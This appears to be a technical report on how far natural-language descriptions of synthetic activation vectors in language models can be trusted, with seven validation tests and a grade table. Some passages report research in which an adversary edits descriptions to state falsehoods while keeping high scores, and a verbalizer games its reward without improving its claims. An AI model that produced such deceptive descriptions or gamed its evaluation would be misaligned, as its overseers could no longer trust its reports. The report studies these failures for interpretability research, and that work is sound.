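The successful decoders predicted something that stayed the same when the input changed. A video has the same meaning whether someone watches or remembers it, and a word is the same whether someone tries to say it or only thinks it. Horikawa tested this by training decoders to predict different features. Language model features transferred best from watching to recall, followed by CLIP features. Features from a network trained to recognise objects and actions in videos transferred less well, though its deeper layers did better than its early ones.

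The convincing cases also had a check that didn't depend on the decoder. The experimenters knew the requested picture, the video or the order of the numbers, and the score expected from guessing. They also tested at least one other way the decoder could have got the answer, such as from the cue or from a language model's tendencies. Koide-Majima and colleagues knew the target and the chance level too, but they scored the pictures with a measure that was part of the method that produced them. MindEye2 failed, but its evaluation was sound and revealed a weakness that tests on seen pictures had missed.

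Nearly all these results concern things that people had already seen or words that the experimenters had chosen. According to Zhang and colleagues, every study that scored a reconstruction of an imagined picture against an actual image used an image that the person had memorised. The nearest exception is the set of words in NSD-Imagery, such as "banana", for which each person could imagine a picture of their own. Excluding Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder, judges matched the reconstructions to the right word between 56% and 78% of the time, depending on the decoder. This is evidence that a decoder can pick up the concept, but there is no record of the imagined picture to compare with the reconstruction.

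## Criteria for trusting a description of an off-manifold vector

A synthetic vector has no source text to check a description against, but seven tests can help show whether the description depends on the vector as a genuine reading would. Four are adapted from brain decoding: comparing results with shuffled data, holding whole categories out of training, passing the input through a bottleneck, and comparing decoders with different priors. The other three come from work on language models, where researchers already measure distances from natural activations, add and reverse vectors, and steer with them. This report adapted the brain-decoding tests to activation decoders and compiled the full list. No published study seems to have applied all seven tests to one decoder.

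### Distance from natural and training vectors

Before decoding a vector, a researcher should record how they made it, its norm, its projection on the mean activation and whether the decoder trained on anything similar. Most verbalizers discard the norm, so it can't be recovered from the description. An off-manifold vector may still resemble the decoder's training data, since a verbalizer such as that of Meng and colleagues trains on single feature directions.

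An altered activation's distance from the original means little unless it is compared with natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes this comparison in Gemma 3. It measures the cosine between each altered activation and the original, and the ratio of their norms, then compares both with the natural variation at the same token position over 3,000 trials. Steering, replacing activations and adding noise all moved the activations about equally far at two neighbouring positions, but affected the model's stated confidence at only one of them. A general disturbance would probably have affected confidence at both.

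This comparison is lenient, though. Suppose activations have length 1 and the shared component makes up 80% of their squared length. Two unrelated natural activations then have a cosine of about 0.8. Adding a random vector half as long as the activation, at right angles to it, gives

cos = 1/√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

The altered activation is closer to the original than a typical natural one is, although the added part is pure noise.

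A large departure from the manifold doesn't prove a description wrong either. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared how far fine-tuning had moved each activation with how much worse the old NLA reconstructed it. The correlation was −0.74 for Llama and about −0.3 for the two Gemma models, but 0.05 for Qwen. They still recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA, since the check takes little compute.

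This record is mainly useful for choosing controls that depart from natural activations in the same ways as the vector of interest. Without it, a difference between the vector and its controls could come from something other than content, such as a missing shared component.

### Controls of the same kind

A claim in a decoder's description is evidence about the vector only if the decoder makes it more often for this vector than for vectors that lack the content it describes. Otherwise, the claim probably comes from the decoder's prior or from the way the researcher made the vector.

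Random vectors are the easiest and weakest control. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, the reproduction that applied a layer 20 verbalizer to other layers, found that the descriptions beat a random-noise baseline at every layer but did no better than mismatched descriptions at three of them. With only the noise baseline, those three layers would have looked like successes.

Shuffling is a stronger control. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across photographs, and the same can be done with a few hundred vectors of one kind by shuffling the first entry among them, then the second, and so on. This keeps the set's average, so shuffled activations still contain the shared component, but it breaks up the combination of entries that belonged to any one text.

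The best controls are unrelated vectors made the same way. For a difference between a fine-tuned model and its original, these are differences from other fine-tunes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used such controls to discover that their NLA produced "book" for almost anything. For a steering vector averaged over many pairs of prompts, a researcher could reverse exactly half of the pairs before averaging. This cancels the contrast that all the pairs share but keeps the prompts and procedure the same. The halves have to be equal because rescaling would magnify any remaining contrast.

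Controls can also be vectors very similar to the one being described, like the closely matched texts that Lek and colleagues used. For a vector that steers towards French, a suitable control would be one that steers towards Spanish. A decoder that writes "a Romance language" for both has detected something they share, but it hasn't distinguished them.

### A worked example

Suppose the word "Russian" appears in 30% of a verbalizer's descriptions of a steering vector. If it also appears in 28% of the descriptions of control vectors, the likelihood ratio is

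0.30 / 0.28 ≈ 1.07

and the word tells us almost nothing. If the controls give 2%, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. Say the odds that the vector has anything to do with Russian were 1 to 20 beforehand. After reading the word in one description, they are

15 × 1/20 = 0.75

which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%. With the 28% controls, the probability rises only from 4.8% to 5.1%. So even a word that is fifteen times as common as in the controls can be more likely wrong than right, if it was an unlikely claim to begin with.

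The calculation assumes that the verbalizer writes "Russian" 30% of the time when a vector has that content. Strictly, a researcher can estimate this rate only from other vectors known to have the content. The control vectors must lack the content but otherwise resemble the vector being described, and there must be enough of them. A rate of 2% in 50 control descriptions is a single hit, so the true rate could plausibly be 10%, which would lower the ratio to 3 and the probability to 13%.

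It also assumes a single description. Three mentions in ten descriptions of the same vector do not multiply the odds by 15 three times, because all ten come from the same input and the same decoder. The average control rate can hide this dependence. If one control vector in fifty always produces the word and the other 49 never do, the average is still 2%, but ten mentions in ten descriptions are no better evidence than one. Hidden-word differences taken from tokens before the user's request were close to this case, with each word appearing almost always or almost never.

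Finally, the researcher must have chosen the word in advance. If a reader might find any of 1,000 words significant, and each has a control rate of 2%, the average description will contain 20 of them regardless of what the vector encodes.

### Content held out of training

A decoder might do well against controls simply by sorting vectors into categories it trained on. Brain decoders often did this, and the failure became obvious only when researchers removed a category from training. A similar test for a verbalizer would remove every training vector about animals, retrain the verbalizer, and use it to decode a steering vector towards zebras. The test should also include a second verbalizer trained without the same number of vectors on other subjects, to show how much of any decline comes from having less data. If the first verbalizer describes savannas or striped shirts, it is probably replacing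 unfamiliar content with the closest content from its training.

The score should depend on whether the description names the animal. Choosing between two candidate answers is too easy, because a decoder that recognises only broad categories can score above 95%.

Training data can easily contain hints of the category being tested. Shirakawa and colleagues point to a study that tried to reconstruct music from brain scans using 540 pieces in ten genres, where the training and test sets shared the same genres. In another dataset, many frames of the test film were nearly identical to frames of the training films. SAE dictionaries have a similar problem because they can contain several features for almost the same thing, such as "lessons learned" and "lessons". Holding out individual features, as Meng and colleagues did, is therefore a weaker test than holding out a subject.

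Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept seven secret words out of their further training, which is the closest thing to a held-out category for differences. But they kept the words out of only that last stage, and the NLAs' original training on web text must have included plenty of activations about snow and flags.

This test shows whether the verbalizer can connect an unfamiliar kind of vector to a word it already had. The brain experiments tested the same thing. The verbalizer started as a language model that had the word "zebra", and no version of the test can remove that word.

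### How much of the vector the description needs

Mayo and colleagues found that 50 numbers from a brain scan were enough for a decoder to reach most of its usual score. A similar test for a synthetic vector keeps only its components along the k directions in which vectors of its kind vary most. The researcher decodes this reduced vector and raises k until the description stabilises. If the decoder already describes a French cookery blog at k = 2, the two components might identify the language, but the decoder probably supplied the blog and the cookery. The reduced vector is also synthetic, so it needs its own controls.

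The test also works in reverse. Let u be a direction of length 1 for French, found without the decoder. Then

v′ = v − (v · u)u

is the vector with that direction removed. If the description of v′ mentions French as often as before, the claim didn't depend on u. French may be spread over several directions, or the decoder may have added it for some other reason.

Reconstruction scores cannot replace this test because, as Šekrst and Geld argue, text can score well by identifying the activation, whether or not the text is true. Quoting the source text can be enough to earn much of the score. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on activations from twelve consecutive tokens, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text, compared with 2.8 for their basic NLA. A reconstructor given the last twelve tokens of the source text instead of a description reached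 an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA.

False claims don't necessarily lower the score much either. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions so that they stated falsehoods while scoring as high as possible. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the falsehoods would otherwise have caused.

A test also loses value once developers train on it. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but individual claims, checked separately, did not improve. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training instead of only briefly at the end, the descriptions became vaguer. Anyone evaluating a decoder should therefore find out what it was rewarded for and test something else.

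### Sums, reversals and gradual movement

If a decoder responds to a vector's content, its descriptions should change predictably when a researcher adds, subtracts or reverses vectors. NLAs pass one such test, word analogies, but the sums in that test keep the component that the vectors share, while taking only the difference between two vectors removes it.

For bare differences, the researcher can decode both h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. Suppose h₁ comes from a model trained to hide the word "moon" and h₂ from the original. "Moon" should be common in descriptions of the first difference and rare in descriptions of the second. If it is equally common in both, the decoder has detected the subject but not which model has more of it. Reversing a single feature direction is less informative because, as Meng and colleagues note, SAEs don't represent opposite concepts as the two signs of one feature. We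 therefore don't know what the right description of the reversed direction would be.

The most useful version of this test may be a gradual path from a natural activation h, whose text the researcher can read, towards the synthetic vector v:

h(t) = h + t‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The table shows how quickly this moves away from natural activations if v is orthogonal to both h and the shared component, which again makes up 80% of the squared length of h.

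| t | Angle from h | Shared component's part of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 80% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 64% |
| 1 | 45° | 40% |
| 2 | 63° | 16% |
| 5 | 79° | 3% |

At t = 0 the description should fit the text. As t grows, claims about the text should become rarer and claims about v more common. If "French" first appears at t = 0.5 and is still there at t = 5, the description of v alone is more credible, because an unbroken series of descriptions connects it to one we can check. If "French" appears at t = 0.5 and then gives way to something unrelated to either vector, it is better to use the descriptions at low t. The pirate vector, which an oracle could describe at low strength but not at full strength, was probably an example.

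A verbalizer may have plateaus like those around GPT-2's natural activations, so a sudden change along the path isn't necessarily a failure. A claim that appears, vanishes and returns as t rises is more worrying. The researcher should also repeat the path from several natural activations and with a random vector in place of v, to check whether the decoder writes "French" whenever its input becomes unusual.

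### Confirmation from outside the decoder

An independent way to check a description of a steering vector is to predict its effect from the description before steering with the vector. A random vector of the same length should not produce the predicted effect.

This check can also show that a decoder was right to leave something out. Bazzani and Mossing dropped xylophones from their list of steering concepts because the vector made from passages about xylophones didn't make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. A verbalizer that omitted xylophones could therefore have described the vector's effect correctly, even though it missed the vector's source.

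When the vector comes from a real prompt, another option is to change the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in a message that Claude had answered in Russian. Claude still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't the whole cause.

Some datasets include facts about the writers. Bazzani and Mossing decoded activations from English essays whose writers had recorded their native language, and Qwen3-8B generally identified that language more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essays themselves. Nobody appears to have used such data for synthetic vectors, but it would be simple. The average activation on essays by Japanese speakers minus the average on essays by Korean speakers should contain information about native language, as long as both groups wrote on the same topics.

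A linear classifier is a good second opinion on differences because it has no trouble with subtraction:

w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂

A linear probe's score for the difference between two natural activations follows exactly from its scores on those activations, but the probe can only find information that is linearly readable. In Dingeto's experiment with the adversary, a classifier still separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95 when the target model had been trained to keep the relevant facts readable, compared with 0.51, roughly chance, for an ordinary model.

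Descriptions may be least reliable about what a model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predicting the effect of a steering vector is a similar problem, so a verbalizer that names a vector's subject well may still be a poor guide to its effect.

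### Decoders with different priors

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the one that started normally. Someone with only one of these NLAs could not tell from its reconstruction score which one they had, but comparing both NLAs' descriptions of the same vector would at least show that they disagree.

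Agreement between decoders is valuable to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose a second decoder also writes "Russian" and has the same rates of 30% and 2%. If the two decoders' errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

15 × 15 = 225

The probability then rises from 43% to 92%. If the two decoders always make the same errors, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 43%.

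Actual decoders are only partly independent of one another. Oracles and NLAs for the same target model usually begin as copies of it and train on similar web text, and many learned their first descriptions from a version of Claude. Comparing two decoders that differ in all of these respects would be more informative than comparing two trained the same way. But a disagreement doesn't show which decoder is wrong, since one may have left out a true claim for lack of space.

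One can also replace only the reconstructor of an NLA, as Dingeto did to expose private codes. Reconstruction depended on the code words in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with a separately trained one.

Retraining the same decoder from a different random start is the least demanding comparison, but it can show how much results vary by chance. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA three times. Results on their test for invented facts varied so much between runs that they didn't use the test to compare versions. Meng and colleagues report a single run for each of their verbalizers, so small differences between the verbalizers may be due to chance.

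### Where the brain analogy fails

Activations are much easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can produce millions of them, repeat any one exactly and insert any vector into the model to observe the effect. A neuroscientist has perhaps 30,000 noisy scans per person and cannot put a chosen pattern of activity into all the voxels. The gradual path and the steering test therefore have no real counterpart in the imaging studies, but researchers who work with activations have less excuse for omitting them.

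In other respects, synthetic vectors are a harder case than brain scans. The person in the scanner was always looking at, imagining or thinking about something, so the decoder's output can be right or wrong about it. A steered activation may be a state that the model never enters on any text, in which case there is no answer to what the model was thinking. A verbalizer copied from the target model also starts with the target's knowledge, whereas a brain decoder never has its subject's memories.

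### Grades for five kinds of vector

None of the seven tests covers vectors that someone has optimised against the decoder. For other vectors, the evidence supports these grades:

| Vector | Strongest evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered activation | Mentions of the concept follow the strength and sign of the steering | Few random controls and no held-out categories | Good for naming the concept |
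| Feature direction | Descriptions of held-out features predict activating text and, in some models, behaviour | Applies mainly to decoders trained on features | Good with such a decoder, otherwise doubtful |
| Difference | Hidden words appear far more often than for other fine-tunes | Words such as "book", irrelevant genre labels, no test of reversal | Fair, as a source of leads |
| Rescaled vector | Verbalizers that discard the norm receive the same input as before | Claims about strength have no basis | Same as the original vector |
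| Random vector | None | No content to describe | Useful only as a control |

Steered activations get the best grade largely because they still contain the original activation. The grade applies to vectors up to about the length of a typical activation, which is the strength Bazzani and Mossing used for their main scores. It also applies more to a description's subject than to its details, because details are often wrong even for natural activations.

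The grade for feature directions depends on the model and layer as well as the decoder, since results were much worse in small models and late layers. Meng and colleagues' examples of sums and reversals are too selective to raise the grade.

A steering vector decoded by itself should be treated like a difference between activations, but there is less evidence that its description can be trusted. Most of the successes with differences come from models fine-tuned to hide a single word, while a steering vector may combine a concept with the style and subject of hundreds of prompts. A researcher who wants to know what a steering vector contains should therefore add it to several natural activations at moderate strength, decode each activation with and without the vector, and look for claims that appear only with it.
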